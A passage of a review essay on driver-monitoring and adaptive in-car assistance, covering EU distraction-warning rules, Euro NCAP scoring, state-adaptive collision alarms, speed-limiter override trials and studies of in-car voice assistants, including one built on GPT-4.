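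Together these provisions leave almost no room for a stored profile in the compulsory warning. The system can't recognise Ana when she sits down, and the gaze measurements from her last trip should no longer exist. A manufacturer might let Ana pick her name from a menu or use her own key, since neither involves biometrics, but the deletion rule would still apply to her gaze data. The manufacturer would have to argue that a number derived from the data, such as her usual head angle, doesn't count as the data, or that the system needs that number to work. The second argument looks weak, because the rules already give every car a minute of driving at 20 km/h or more to calibrate itself.

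A car can still learn a baseline during a trip and discard it at the end. The annexes let manufacturers adapt the warning to previous events, the driver's behaviour, the road and the weather, as long as it meets the requirements for being seen, heard or felt. However, the permitted glance times are maximums, so adapting the trigger to the driver can only make the warning come sooner.

Article 6(3) covers distraction and drowsiness warnings. It doesn't cover a collision alarm like Panou's, which learned the driver's usual following distance from the radar, though general data protection law may still apply to such an alarm.

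### What Euro NCAP rewards

Manufacturers that want a high safety rating have to do more than the law requires. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives points for detecting a single look away of three to four seconds at speeds of 20 km/h and above. It also gives points for detecting short glances that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, although manufacturers may propose another method. The test driver looks at places the law leaves out, including the side windows, the rear passenger and a phone held in view of the windscreen.

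The protocol also gives points for making collision or lane assistance more sensitive while the driver is distracted. This accounts for 9.5 of the 15 points available for distraction, and warning the driver accounts for the other 5.5. For glances at the mirrors or instruments, manufacturers earn points only for the change in sensitivity, so they have no incentive to warn drivers who are checking their mirrors.

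For full credit, the collision alarm or automatic braking must trigger at least 0.2 seconds earlier for a distracted driver than for an attentive one. The earlier setting must take effect within a second of the driver looking away. In some of the harder frontal crash tests, Euro NCAP lets the car leave out the alarm or braking when the driver is attentive. *On-road driving*, a Euro NCAP guide for the public, states that a car needs this link between driver state and assistance to get the highest ratings.

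This is state-adaptive design. The protocol rules out the simplest kind of personalisation, a sensitivity setting the driver can choose. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) requires the laboratory to check that drivers can't adjust the thresholds.

If the car also adjusts its assistance, the manufacturer may let drivers turn off distraction warnings for the rest of the journey by acknowledging the first one. This could help with drivers who would otherwise switch the system off, because the collision alarm can still sound earlier when they look away. Test drivers log irrelevant warnings on public roads, and Euro NCAP can withhold points if it finds serious problems with driver acceptance.

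### Why detection differs between people

Some drivers turn their heads towards whatever they want to see, and others move mainly their eyes. Euro NCAP calls these "owl" and "lizard" movements and tests both. When the camera cannot see the eyes, for example behind dark glasses, AttenD uses the direction of the nose instead and treats the driver as attentive if it points forward and not too far down. In that case, an owl who turned fully towards a low screen for three seconds would get a warning, but a lizard would not.

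Kircher and colleagues avoided some of these problems by recruiting only drivers without glasses, beards or heavy mascara, so their results come from faces that are easy to track. The Euro NCAP protocol requires the system to work for drivers aged 16 to 80 of all skin tones, including those with clear glasses, beards over 15 cm long and eyelid openings from 6 to 12 mm. If the driver has a hat, a long fringe, thick eyelash make-up or very dark sunglasses, the system may stop working as long as it informs the driver within ten seconds. A system that meets these requirements can still work better for some drivers than for others.

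A personal baseline could correct part of the difference. Suppose the shape of Ben's eyelids makes the camera read his gaze as 5 degrees too high. When he looks at a screen 33 degrees below eye level, the software records 28 degrees, which is outside the European zone, and the car never warns him. If the software first finds the direction in which Ben looks most often and assumes that this is the road, it can detect the error and correct the reading to 33 degrees. Kircher and colleagues compared AttenD with a road-centre measure that did something similar. They recalculated the centre for each drive because people change their seating position. This correction needs no stored profile and fits within the minute of calibration that the law allows.

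### Fitting the threshold as well as the camera

A bigger step is to judge distraction against the driver's own normal behaviour. Garcia-Constantino, Missier and colleagues (2014) made an early case for this in *Measuring the impact of cognitive distractions on driving performance using time series*. They studied mental distraction, which a gaze timer can miss, and used no camera. Sixteen volunteers each drove the same simulated route five times. On four drives they answered questions from a caller or a passenger in the back, and on the other nobody spoke to them.

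The researchers recorded signals such as speed, steering and heart rate, and compared each drive with the same person's quiet drive. For each signal they measured the distance from the quiet drive before the conversation, $\Delta_b$, and during it, $\Delta_d$. They then calculated the relative change:

$$\frac{|\Delta_b - \Delta_d|}{\Delta_b}$$

Garcia-Constantino and colleagues reported signals that changed detectably in every driver, but the size of the change varied widely from person to person. They concluded that safety systems need a model of each individual.

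The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The measure depends heavily on how closely the driver happened to match the quiet drive before the conversation began. If one driver's distance grows from 2 to 6 and another's from 4 to 8, both increases are 4, but the first driver scores 2 and the second scores 1. Each person had only one quiet drive, and the traffic was random, so some of the variation could be chance.

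Neither this experiment nor the Swedish one compared a general detector with one fitted to each driver, so they give reasons to expect an improvement but don't measure its size. A fair comparison would run both detectors on the same people, using trips that the personal one had not learned from, and report the results driver by driver, because an average can hide a serious failure. If a detector is 99% accurate for nine drivers and 59% accurate for the tenth, its average is still 95%.

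Even an accurate personal baseline shows only what is normal for a driver, which may not be safe. An earlier design by Victor, which Kircher and colleagues describe, warned drivers when their gaze stayed near the centre of the road for less than 58% of a minute, meaning they looked elsewhere for more than about 25 seconds. Suppose one driver normally scores 75% on this measure and another 60%. A personal threshold set 15 points below each driver's norm would be 60% for the first and 45% for the second. The second driver, who already looks away more, could then look elsewhere for 33 seconds of each minute without a warning. Personal headway alarms have the same problem with drivers who normally follow closely.

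A car can also learn a driver's baseline from a bad sample. In the European test, the car calibrates while the driver is doing nothing else. A real driver may spend the first minute of a trip typing in a destination, and the car could then learn that looking at the screen is normal.

### The case for one limit

A car at 130 km/h covers 126 metres in 3.5 seconds. Differences in drivers' reaction times are small by comparison. The gap between the fastest and slowest of Panou's ten drivers was about a third of a second, or 12 metres at that speed. A personal limit could take into account how well someone anticipates hazards or chooses when to look away, but the distance the car covers during a glance depends only on its speed and the length of the glance.

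A fixed limit is also much easier to test. In the European procedure, a test driver looks at up to fourteen places in the cabin in each of two speed ranges, and the laboratory times the warnings. The results should apply to every car of that type. If the limit depended on what each car had learned, the laboratory would have to test the learning process as well, with many drivers over long periods of driving.

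However, passing the test doesn't show that a detector is reliable, least of all for a driver with glasses and a beard. If the car misses a glance, the laboratory repeats the test up to twice, and the car fails only if it misses both repeats as well. A detector that missed three glances in ten at random would still pass at any one place about 97% of the time, though it would have less than an even chance of passing at all fourteen places in both speed ranges.

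With a shared limit, people who switch between cars should also know what to expect. Current rules achieve this only in part, because manufacturers may warn sooner and watch a larger area than the law requires, and Euro NCAP lets them choose any limit between three and four seconds.

The argument from distance supports a common limit for all drivers, but it also suggests that the limit should get shorter as speed rises. The European rule has two bands, so a driver at 130 km/h gets the same 3.5 seconds as a driver at 50. Drivers don't seem to compensate for this. In the Swedish test, gaze patterns around the warnings were much the same in all four speed ranges, although the data at the highest speeds came largely from one person.

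A later version of AttenD, by Ahlström, Georgoulas and Kircher, adapts to the situation instead of the driver. According to *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring*, it has a separate buffer for each thing the driver needs to watch, such as the road ahead, the mirrors and the instruments. Drivers need to check the mirrors more often near a slip road and the speedometer less often at low speed, so the buffers change at different rates. Ahlström and colleagues tried it in a simulator with 16 bus drivers, to make sure they were attentive before they took back control from an automated docking system.

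## Adapting to the driver's attention from moment to moment

A car that can detect when the driver looks away can both tell the driver to look back and adjust its collision alarm. The alarm comes earlier or more forcefully while the driver is looking away, and later, more softly or not at all while the driver is watching the road. Euro NCAP already rewards this approach, known as state-adaptive design.

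Adapting to the driver's attention is meant to escape what researchers call the warning dilemma, which Smith, Witt and colleagues describe in *Adapting Collision Warnings to Real-Time Estimates of Driver Distraction*. In simulators, distracted drivers who don't expect the car ahead to brake often take more than 3 seconds to respond. Attentive drivers on test tracks have responded in under 1 second, although they were probably on their guard. An alarm timed for a 3-second reaction would sound so often that drivers would stop believing it, while one timed for a 1-second reaction would come too late for somebody reading a phone. A designer who knows nothing about the driver's attention therefore settles on about 1.5 seconds. The choice of sound is also a compromise, because the sounds that grab attention fastest annoy people most.

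Drivers found many alerts unhelpful in a US field trial that Smith and colleagues describe. The 96 participants drove cars with a collision alarm for four weeks and later reviewed their own alerts. They judged 53% of alerts useful when the vehicle ahead had stayed in their lane, 33% when it was moving in or out of the lane, and 14% when the object, often a bridge or a roadside sign, had never been in the lane. A car that gave no alerts while the driver was watching the road would remove many of the unhelpful ones, including the false alerts that personal timing leaves in place.

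### The SAVE-IT programme

The most thorough attempt to build such a system was SAVE-IT (Safety Vehicles Using Adaptive Interface Technology). Delphi Electronics & Safety, a car-parts maker, led the programme from 2003 under a US government contract, with partners including Ford and the universities of Iowa and Michigan.

The team started from a simple model of how crashes happen. A car ahead brakes without warning, and the driver behind usually brakes in time. A crash happens when something interferes with that response, most often the driver looking away. The model drew on the 100-Car Study, which recorded people's everyday driving. In 11 of the study's 15 crashes into a vehicle ahead, the driver had looked away from the road just before or just as the trouble began. If the model is right, an alarm is mostly redundant for attentive drivers, and a car can leave it out for them with little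 harm.

Smith, Bakowski and Witt (2008), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology*, list four ways to put this into practice.

| What changes | Driver watching the road | Driver looking away |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Later alarm | Earlier alarm |
| Signal | Milder, such as a light with no tone | Stronger, such as a light and a tone |
| Suppression | No alarm | Standard alarm |
| Location | Standard alarm | Extra warning where the driver is looking |

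The experiment used 150 Delphi employees in a driving simulator, in groups of ten. Each person faced only one emergency, because drivers in an earlier experiment had responded 1.32 seconds sooner the second time. In the distracted groups, text scrolled across the centre console as the car ahead braked. The warning was a burst of red flashes, with or without a tone, that drew drivers' eyes to the middle of the road.

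Among distracted drivers, 15 of 20 crashed with no warning, 9 of 20 with flashes alone and 3 of 17 with flashes and a tone. Among attentive drivers, 3 of 19 crashed with no warning, and neither version of the warning made a detectable difference. In a separate comparison, the car ahead braked more gently and the warning came either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds afterwards. Distracted drivers who got the earlier warning began to brake 0.85 seconds sooner, at 2.26 seconds instead of 3.11. None of those nine drivers crashed, compared with two of the ten warned later.

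This strongly supports warning distracted drivers early and loudly, but the case for leaving attentive drivers alone is weaker. If a warning halved a crash rate of 15%, the effect would be hard to detect with groups of 20. In an earlier simulator experiment by other researchers, attentive drivers crashed 14% of the time without a warning and never with one. Smith and colleagues suggest that it helped there because low-contrast projectors made the braking car hard to see, or because the warning came earlier. Real drivers also face poor contrast, in fog or low sun, and may then need the alarm even when they are watching the road.

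An extra warning icon on the console, where distracted drivers were already looking, didn't help and seemed if anything to slow them down. Adapting to mental distraction didn't work either. In an experiment with 24 drivers, those doing a visual task found the adaptive collision warnings more useful and trustworthy than did those doing a purely mental task, who showed no clear preference for any adaptive version. Yet in two of the 15 recorded crashes the driver had seemed lost in thought, which a gaze camera would miss. Smith and colleagues therefore thought it safer to delay or soften the collision alarm for attentive drivers than to silence it.

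The version tested on real roads assumed that a driver facing forward could react in 0.5 seconds, so in that case the alarm sounded only at the last moment. Over 1,698 miles, 14 drivers heard 64 alerts from the standard system and 19 from the adaptive one. Ten of the 13 drivers with a clear preference chose the adaptive system. The standard system was a weak comparison, though, because it sounded 75 times per 1,000 miles, against 14 in the earlier field trial. Even the adaptive version sounded 22 times per 1,000 miles.

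### When attentive drivers want the alarm

A German simulator test of an emergency-braking system for sports cars, with 72 participants, had less favourable results for the quiet setting. The makers worried that sports-car drivers find ordinary alarms so irritating that they switch the system off. The near-production version warned with a light and a sound, then jabbed the brakes briefly, then braked partially, all at fixed times. Two adaptive versions gave the first warning earlier, at 4 seconds before collision, when the driver was distracted. When the driver was attentive, they dropped the sound and the brake jab, and waited until 1.6 seconds before collision to show a visual warning and brake partially. The two differed only in the display, which was a small symbol in one and a bar projected in the driver's line of sight in the other.

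Participants first drove on a country road at 100 km/h until a tractor pulled out in front of them. Half were counting red crosses on a screen at the time. The adaptive versions gave these distracted drivers four times as many warnings as the fixed one, and every driver they warned braked after the first stage. The fixed version had to jab the brakes twice and brake partially once. All the attentive drivers braked before any version stepped in, so the test could not show whether a later warning is safe for them.

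Participants then sat in a car that drove itself through several near-collisions and compared two of the versions. For attentive driving, nearly 60% rated the fixed timing as just right, compared with 32% for each adaptive version, which 40% found a little too late. Overall, 49% preferred the adaptive version with the projected bar, 31% the fixed one and 20% the adaptive one with the symbol, but the differences were not statistically significant. Participants seem to have liked the projected bar more than the adaptive timing. This fits Abe and Richardson's finding that drivers expect an alarm before they brake. But anyone would want a warning in a near-collision. State adaptation is meant to prevent the annoyance caused by weeks of unneeded alarms, which an afternoon in a simulator can't reproduce.

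### Steering help that follows the driver's grip

Adapting to the driver's state can also change how hard a car intervenes. In *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control*, Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021) tested a motor that nudges the steering wheel along the right path. Eighteen mostly young male drivers made double lane changes at 50 km/h in a simulator, with and without a mental-arithmetic task. In the fixed version, the motor always pushed at a quarter of the strength it would need to steer by itself. In the adaptive version, an armband measured the electrical activity of the forearm muscles as a sign of grip. The motor pushed at full strength when the driver wasn't gripping the wheel, and its push fell to zero at maximum grip.

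Distracted drivers ended the first lane change an average of 43 cm from the lane's centre with no help, 36 cm with fixed help and 32 cm with adaptive help. The difference between fixed and adaptive help was only a statistical tendency, and neither helped in the second lane change. Drivers preferred the adaptive version and put less effort into steering with it, but their ratings of overall workload did not differ significantly.

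The comparison makes it hard to credit the adaptation, because the adaptive motor was also much stronger than the fixed one. Drivers gripped at only about 7% of their maximum, so the adaptive motor usually pushed at around 93% of full strength, nearly four times as hard as the fixed motor. Wang and colleagues did not test a fixed motor of the same strength. Distraction also left the drivers' grip almost unchanged, so the armband could hardly detect it.

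### When the strong warning doesn't come

All of these systems can mistake a distracted driver for an attentive one. Reinmüller (2019), in *Towards the Adaptation of Warning Driver Assistance*, reports that distraction detectors are usually less than 90% accurate, and that changing light makes camera-based detection less reliable. In one lane departure system she reviews, silencing the warning for drivers judged attentive reduced false alarms but increased the number of distracted drivers who got no warning.

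Part of the harm can be calculated. Suppose two cars are travelling at 130 km/h and the distracted driver behind needs 2.5 seconds to react. The standard alarm, timed for 1.5 seconds, sounds at 54 metres, 36 metres too late. An adaptive alarm that detects the distraction sounds at 90 metres, in time. If it misses the distraction and uses SAVE-IT's 0.5-second setting, it sounds at 18 metres, 72 metres too late. On average, the adaptive alarm is late by a shorter distance than the standard one unless the camera misses half or more of the driver's looks away from the road. If the damage grows with the square of that distance, the limit falls to a quarter. An adaptive alarm with detectors as good as those Reinmüller describes would still do better than the standard alarm.

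That calculation treats drivers as if they behaved the same with either alarm, and Reinmüller's three experiments suggest that they don't.

In the first study, 46 people drove a car on a test track and pressed a button whenever they got a signal. During conversations with a passenger the signal was usually a sound plus a vibration, and at other times it was usually a sound alone. In a fifth of cases the signals were swapped. For comparison, the same drivers also used a version with the whole scheme reversed. The vibration made up for some of the slowing that conversation caused. When drivers in conversation got only the sound, they reacted more slowly than the conversation and the weaker signal could explain, but only in the group that knew how the system worked. The other drivers never worked out how the signals were chosen.

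The second experiment tested collision warnings in a moving simulator with 48 drivers. The ordinary system always warned with a light. The adaptive system used the same light for attentive drivers but added a steering-wheel vibration or a brief pulse of the brakes for distracted ones, and it gave the wrong warning in 20% of emergencies. When it wrongly gave distracted drivers the light alone, they braked later and had more near-crashes than when the ordinary system gave them the light. The warning and the distracting task were the same, so the difference came from what the drivers expected. *Adaptive forward collision warnings* (Reinmueller and Steinhauser, 2019), the journal version, attributes the harm to both the loss of the extra help and the distracted driver's reliance on it.

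Correct warnings helped distracted drivers, but the adaptive system showed no overall advantage over the ordinary one, even when Reinmüller counted only the emergencies in which it warned correctly. Attentive drivers tended to respond less safely to the adaptive system's light than to the same light from the ordinary system. Reinmüller suspects that the adaptive system's errors had made them less sure of it.

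The third experiment removed the errors and nearly all the emergencies. Reinmueller, Kiesel and Steinhauser (2020), in *Adverse Behavioral Adaptation to Adaptive Forward Collision Warning Systems*, had 48 people drive in a simulator while working on an in-car task. They drove with an ordinary alarm and with an adaptive one that sounded earlier when a detector found them distracted. For most of the session nothing happened, as on most real journeys, so drivers knew the adaptive alarm only from its description. They still followed the car ahead significantly more closely with it switched on. Drivers who could see on a display whether the system had classified them as distracted also spent more time on the task.

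In an emergency at the very end, distracted drivers reacted faster with the adaptive alarm but did not generally avoid a crash by a wider margin. Reinmüller suggests that drivers who braked late made up for it by braking harder. Closer following could also use up some of the extra time the alarm provides.

These findings are strong evidence against the idea, because they result from an expectation that any advertisement would create. However, the first experiment measured button presses rather than braking, and in the first two, drivers met the system's errors far more often than they would on the road, where years may pass between emergencies. With long use, drivers could come to rely on the system either more or less than they did in the laboratory.

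### A floor under the alarm, and what to tell the driver

One way to limit the harm from missed detections is never to warn later or more weakly than the standard system. This would remove the harm from late or weak warnings, but not the harm that comes from drivers' expectations. In Reinmüller's second experiment, the adaptive system gave exactly the standard warning when it failed, and drivers still did worse than with the standard system. Keeping the standard warning as a minimum also keeps the unneeded alarms for attentive drivers, and reducing those was half the reason to adapt. Euro NCAP requires the warning to return to its normal setting when monitoring fails, but this helps only if the car detects the failure, and a camera that mistakes a look at the lap for a look at the road won't report a fault.

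Only the informed drivers in the first experiment slowed down, so Reinmüller proposes keeping drivers unaware of the adaptation by leaving it out of manuals, advertising and training. Drivers may still notice the pattern over months of use, especially if the two warnings feel very different. Over 85% of drivers in the second experiment preferred the adaptive system, largely because it helped them when distracted, and a manufacturer couldn't advertise that benefit while hiding the adaptation. Smith and colleagues expect that drivers who don't know why the same situation only sometimes triggers an alarm may find the system arbitrary and stop trusting it. It is also hard to justify hiding the adaptation from the person who is legally responsible for the car.

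Others would explain the system to drivers more fully. Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, tested 42 drivers repeatedly in a simulator over a month. When a driver moved towards a car in the next lane, their system resisted the steering or took it over, depending on the danger. Collisions fell as soon as people had the system, and their driving, trust and understanding improved further with practice and training. But that system responded to traffic, which drivers can learn to read. Drivers looking at a phone can't check whether the camera has detected their distraction, so training might teach them to expect help that sometimes doesn't come.

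### Where personal differences remain

For attentive drivers, adapting the alarm to the driver's state can provide most of the benefit of a personal alarm. Only one or two of Panou's ten drivers habitually came closer than half a second to the car ahead, so SAVE-IT's late setting would rarely have sounded for the rest in ordinary following. Fitting such a rare alarm to each driver's reaction time gains little. But if the designer never lets the alarm sound later than the standard timing, quick drivers would still hear alarms they don't need. Personal timing would then still be worth having for them, though not for the calmer drivers, who Jamson and colleagues found had no preference for it.

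In the SAVE-IT simulator, distraction added about 0.9 seconds to the time that unwarned drivers took to brake when following two seconds behind. This is much more than Panou's drivers differed from one another, which supports adapting to the driver's state first. Distracted drivers who got the same early warning during the same task still varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 seconds, calculated from the standard error that Smith and colleagues report. Only lasting differences between drivers would justify personal settings, but each driver braked only once, so the experiment can't show whether the slow ones were always slow or had just looked down at a bad moment.

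A designer can partly avoid the question by timing the distracted setting for the slowest drivers. An early alarm is less of a drawback when the driver is looking away, and the sports-car participants did not seem to mind the extra ones. But a camera that reads one driver's eyes worse than another's will leave that driver on the late setting more often, so the car still needs a personal baseline for gaze. Timing also does not determine what happens after the alarm. Two people may be equally absorbed in a message when the alarm sounds, and one brakes while the other glances up, decides there is no hurry and goes back to typing.

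## Which drivers accept help and which ignore it

A driver's need for help is how much their crash risk would fall if they acted on every intervention, and their receptiveness is how far they actually do so. A driver who glances up at an alarm and goes back to typing needs help as much as one who brakes, but the alarm doesn't help them. Even perfect measurements of a driver's reaction time, gaze and following distance may not show whether they will take the car's advice.

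| | Acts on interventions | Ignores, overrides or switches off |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs much help** | Warnings prevent crashes | Warnings do little, and automatic braking or speed control helps only if the driver leaves it on |
| **Needs little help** | Warnings are mostly redundant, and the driver may come to rely on them | Little is lost on an ordinary day |

Suppose a driver would avoid $n$ crashes by acting on every warning, and acts on a share $r$ of them. The driver then avoids about $nr$ crashes, and the average over all drivers is

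$$\overline{nr} = \bar{n}\,\bar{r} + \mathrm{cov}(n, r)$$

The covariance is positive if the drivers who need help most are more receptive to it than other drivers, and negative if they are less receptive. In a hypothetical example, half of all drivers would each avoid 10 crashes per million trips by acting on every warning, and the other half would avoid 2. If everyone acts on 70% of warnings, the average gain is 4.2 crashes. If the first half acts on only 50% and the second on 90%, average receptiveness is still 70%, but the gain drops to 3.4, a difference that a survey of average acceptance would miss.

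### Who overrode the speed limiter

The best evidence on whether drivers who need help refuse it comes from British trials of intelligent speed adaptation (ISA), a system that keeps the car to the speed limit. Speeding is easy to study because the car records both how people drive without help and every time they refuse it.

Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007), in *Overall Field Trial Results*, analysed 79 drivers in Leeds and Leicestershire who each had an ISA car for six months. The system was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. When it was on, it cut the throttle at the speed limit, braked if the car went more than 2% over, and made the accelerator vibrate if the driver kept pressing. Drivers could override it with a button on the steering wheel or by flooring the accelerator. It came back on by itself once the car dropped below the limit.

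| Speed limit | Distance above the limit, first month | Distance above the limit, ISA on | Distance with ISA overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 43% | 42% | 13% |
| 30 mph | 40% | 35% | 8% |
| 40 mph | 28% | 24% | 8% |
| 50 mph | 28% | 24% | 7% |
| 60 mph | 7% | 6% | 1% |
| 70 mph | 31% | 25% | 16% |

The share of distance driven above the speed limit fell only a little, partly because the engineers had left some tolerance so that the car could reach the limit uphill. Much of the driving therefore clustered just above the limit. The 85th percentile speed, which drivers exceeded 15% of the time, shows the effect more clearly. It fell from 34.7 to 32.2 mph on 30 mph roads and from 78.0 to 73.7 mph on 70 mph roads. Most of that reduction disappeared in the last month, when the system was off.

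Drivers overrode ISA for about 9% of the total distance. The system came back on when they dropped below the limit, so this is roughly the share of the distance over which they insisted on speeding. On 30 mph roads, the overridden distance was about a fifth of the distance they had driven above the limit in the first month, but on 70 mph roads it was about half.

Lai and colleagues saw a general tendency "for those who need [the system] most to use it least". Young drivers overrode the system more than older ones, and men more than women. On fast roads, people who had said in a questionnaire that they intended to speed also overrode it more than those who had not, but the two groups behaved alike on 30 mph roads.

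The trial may understate this tendency. It excluded volunteers with drink-driving convictions or more than two accidents in the previous three years, who were probably among those with the most to gain. Drivers also overrode the system more often as they got used to it, and the researchers found no consistent point at which the increase stopped.

Jamson (2006), in *Would those who need ISA, use it?*, had earlier tested a version that left more to the driver, who had to accept or reject each new speed limit. Eight people drove on real roads and ten in a simulator. On the road, drivers who sped more rated the system lower and used it less, with a correlation of −0.43 between speeding and use. With only eight people, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. Jamson reports it as significant, which is possible only if each driver contributed several data points. In the simulator,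 drivers who sped more again rated the system lower but used it as much as the others did.

Traffic may explain the contrast. On one stretch of the road route, where a 30 mph limit immediately followed a 60 mph section, drivers kept the system on only about 30% of the time, compared with about 60% elsewhere. They said they felt pressured by the cars behind them. Whether drivers accept help therefore depends on the road as well as the person.

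A speed limiter is also a special case, because the people who need it for driving fast refuse it for the same reason. Jamson compares speed limiters to seat belts, citing Evans's finding that American drivers in more severe crashes were less likely to have been wearing a belt. A person who reacts slowly has no such reason to refuse a collision alarm. In the Leeds experiment on personal alarms, drivers who followed closely, and so chose their risk, disliked alarms more than other drivers did.

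Evidence from older drivers gives some support to this distinction. Jonsson, Zajicek and colleagues, in *Thank You, I did not see that*, put 18 people aged 55 to 73 through a simulated route. Twelve heard spoken prompts, such as a warning of thick fog ahead, at 16 points, and six heard none. Drivers without prompts averaged 2.5 accidents, while those with prompts averaged 1.2 or 1.8, depending on the voice. The drivers who heard prompts seem to have taken the advice, although the groups were tiny and included no younger drivers for comparison.

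Asking drivers in advance is a poor way to find out whether they will accept help or ignore it. *Results of Field Trial 2* reports that the British researchers first grouped drivers by their attitude to ISA, but the groups did not behave consistently. The researchers then used intention to speed instead, which predicted speeding reliably but explained only 11% of the variation.

### When the same message helps one driver and harms another

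Some drivers do worse with a message than without it, so their receptiveness can't be described as a share between 0 and 1. *Affective Automotive User Interfaces* (Braun, Weber and Alt, 2021), a review of research on drivers' emotions, describes an American road experiment by Johnson and McKnight with 55 drivers. The car warned them of traffic obstructions ahead to try to prevent anger. With the warnings, drivers prone to anger drove less aggressively, but the others drove more aggressively.

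A fixed policy of warning every driver would help those prone to anger but harm calm ones, and a test that reported only the average might find no effect. Proneness to anger is a lasting trait, so this is one of the clearer cases for personalised design. However, the evidence comes from a single experiment, and the reason for the harm is uncertain. The warning may have given calm drivers something to be annoyed about before they reached the queue.

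The tone of a message may matter as well as its content. Jonsson, Nass and colleagues (2005), in *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State*, showed 40 adults five minutes of either happy or upsetting film clips and then had them drive in a simulator. A recorded passenger called Chris made the same 36 remarks to every driver, such as asking how the car was performing. The voice was energetic and happy for half of each group, and subdued and sad for the other half.

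Drivers whose mood matched the voice had fewer than half as many accidents as those whose mood did not, and talked to it more. Neither the driver's mood nor the type of voice made a significant difference on its own. Jonsson and colleagues concluded that no single voice can work for all drivers.

The result deserves caution because, with ten people in each combination, it is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Matched drivers also did not respond to a car horn significantly faster than mismatched ones. The simulator was a PlayStation 2 running the racing game *Hot Pursuit*, where collisions have few consequences. No group drove without a voice, so the difference could come from a matching voice helping, a mismatched one doing harm, or both. If a mismatched voice does harm, a car that misjudges the driver's mood could be worse than one that has no voice.

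Jonsson and Dahlbäck tried the same idea with personality, which is more lasting than mood. They had 40 people at Oxford Brookes University drive with either a dominant or a submissive voice. Drivers performed two to three times better when the voice matched their own personality. But whatever their personality, they followed instructions better when the voice was dominant, so a single fixed voice was best for compliance.

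In the experiment with older drivers, matching the voice to the driver's age gave worse results. A 73-year-old woman spoke one set of prompts and a 20-year-old woman the other. The drivers found the younger voice far more credible and had fewer accidents with it (1.2 versus 1.8).

### Assistants that talk

In-vehicle assistants can now use language models to write messages that suit the moment instead of playing recordings. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Driver Assistant*, tested whether such messages could persuade people to stop what they were doing. The simulated car had Level 3 automation, so it drove itself and let the person do other things, but could ask them to take over.

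The researchers interviewed 20 drivers and used their answers to set rules for the messages, which had to be short and colloquial, without commands or emphasis on bad consequences. Software based on GPT-4 combined information about the road with data from eye-tracking glasses to determine the timing and content of each message. The researchers compared these messages with simple spoken alerts, such as "Construction zone approaching", that did not depend on what the driver was doing.

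Forty people took part, and the researchers analysed data from 36 of them. Each person rode for 20 minutes with each system, through four five-minute sections of differing risk. They were free to read tweets, type on the car's screen, drink water or fetch something from the back seat. The table gives the average number of these side tasks per person.

| Section | Plain alerts | Persuasive assistant |
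|---|---|---|
| No risk: clear weather, light traffic | 6.31 | 4.51 |
| Low risk: rain, slippery road | 5.46 | 3.66 |
| Medium risk: roadworks, single lane | 5.20 | 3.80 |
| High risk: evening, heavy traffic | 1.66 | 3.11 |

People did 19% fewer side tasks overall with the persuasive assistant, but almost twice as many in the most dangerous section, heavy evening traffic. Xiang and colleagues describe this as a more balanced spread of attention, but it could be less safe. With the assistant, each person did on average about five fewer side tasks across the three easier sections and about one and a half more in the hardest. If a side task in heavy evening traffic is more than about three and a half times as risky as one elsewhere, the total risk went up.

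The politeness that drivers asked for in the interviews may be part of the reason, since a gentle message that doesn't mention bad consequences gives people little cause for alarm. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the wording, because the persuasive system also had an animated character, coloured warning borders and a better-informed trigger. The researchers counted tasks and recorded eye movements, but did not report how quickly or safely people took over the car. Participants rated the persuasive assistant as more useful and were more willing to use it.

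Susak, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ProVoice*, fitted a voice assistant to each driver's ratings. Nineteen people drove a virtual-reality car along the same urban route 28 times, and on each run the assistant offered to redirect them to a parking space. The software could vary the alert's volume, the dashboard's glow, the transparency of an on-screen symbol and how independently the assistant acted. The five levels of independence ranged from giving no help to acting on its own, and included asking for approval and acting unless the driver objected.

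After each run, the driver rated the assistant for mental demand, predictability and usefulness. The software then used Bayesian optimisation to choose the next combination of settings. It fitted a statistical model of how the ratings depended on the settings, and favoured combinations that looked promising or had uncertain predicted ratings. Over the runs, ratings of mental demand fell, while ratings of predictability and usefulness rose.

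Susak and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include control runs with random settings, so some of the improvement could come from practice on a familiar route. They also did not measure any driving or safety outcomes.

In a second condition, a questionnaire about how proactive each person was determined the degree of autonomy, and the software tuned only the rest. Ratings of predictability and usefulness were high from the start. But the questionnaire put 14 people on one step of autonomy and five on the step below, so a single default for everybody would have been nearly the same and might have been rated as highly.

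The interviews suggest that drivers differ in the help they want. One participant wanted the assistant to ask before changing the route, because the driver might prefer to stop right outside the building. Another thought being asked was itself dangerous, because it takes attention from the road. These are opinions, and the ratings can't show which participant was right about their own driving.

### What drivers prefer and what they need

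A system that drivers like better is not necessarily safer. Hasan, McPherson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Dashboard*, showed 147 American drivers videos of simulated hazards and asked them to rank ten kinds of alert. They treated feeling safe as a sign of preference, assuming that rational drivers value safety. Because the participants did not drive, the rankings show which alerts people expect to like, but not which would make them brake soonest.

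Drivers' opinions and behaviour often diverged in studies that recorded both. In the ISA trials, drivers' satisfaction dipped and then rose over the months, while they overrode the system more and more. In the experiment with older drivers, people did slightly better on a combined score of accidents and swerving with the older voice, although they trusted it far less. Braun and colleagues describe a simulator study of 60 German drivers in which an assistant offered entertainment to angry or sad people. Software that read their emotions recorded a better mood, but they were more distracted and drove worse. In other simulator work that Braun and colleagues review, angry drivers who listened to music they had chosen drove more aggressively than those with no music, although they also reacted faster.

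Liking a system does seem to affect whether people use it. On Jamson's road route, the drivers who found ISA useful and pleasant kept it on more. This supports Jamson and colleagues' defence of personal alarms, that drivers will use a system they accept.

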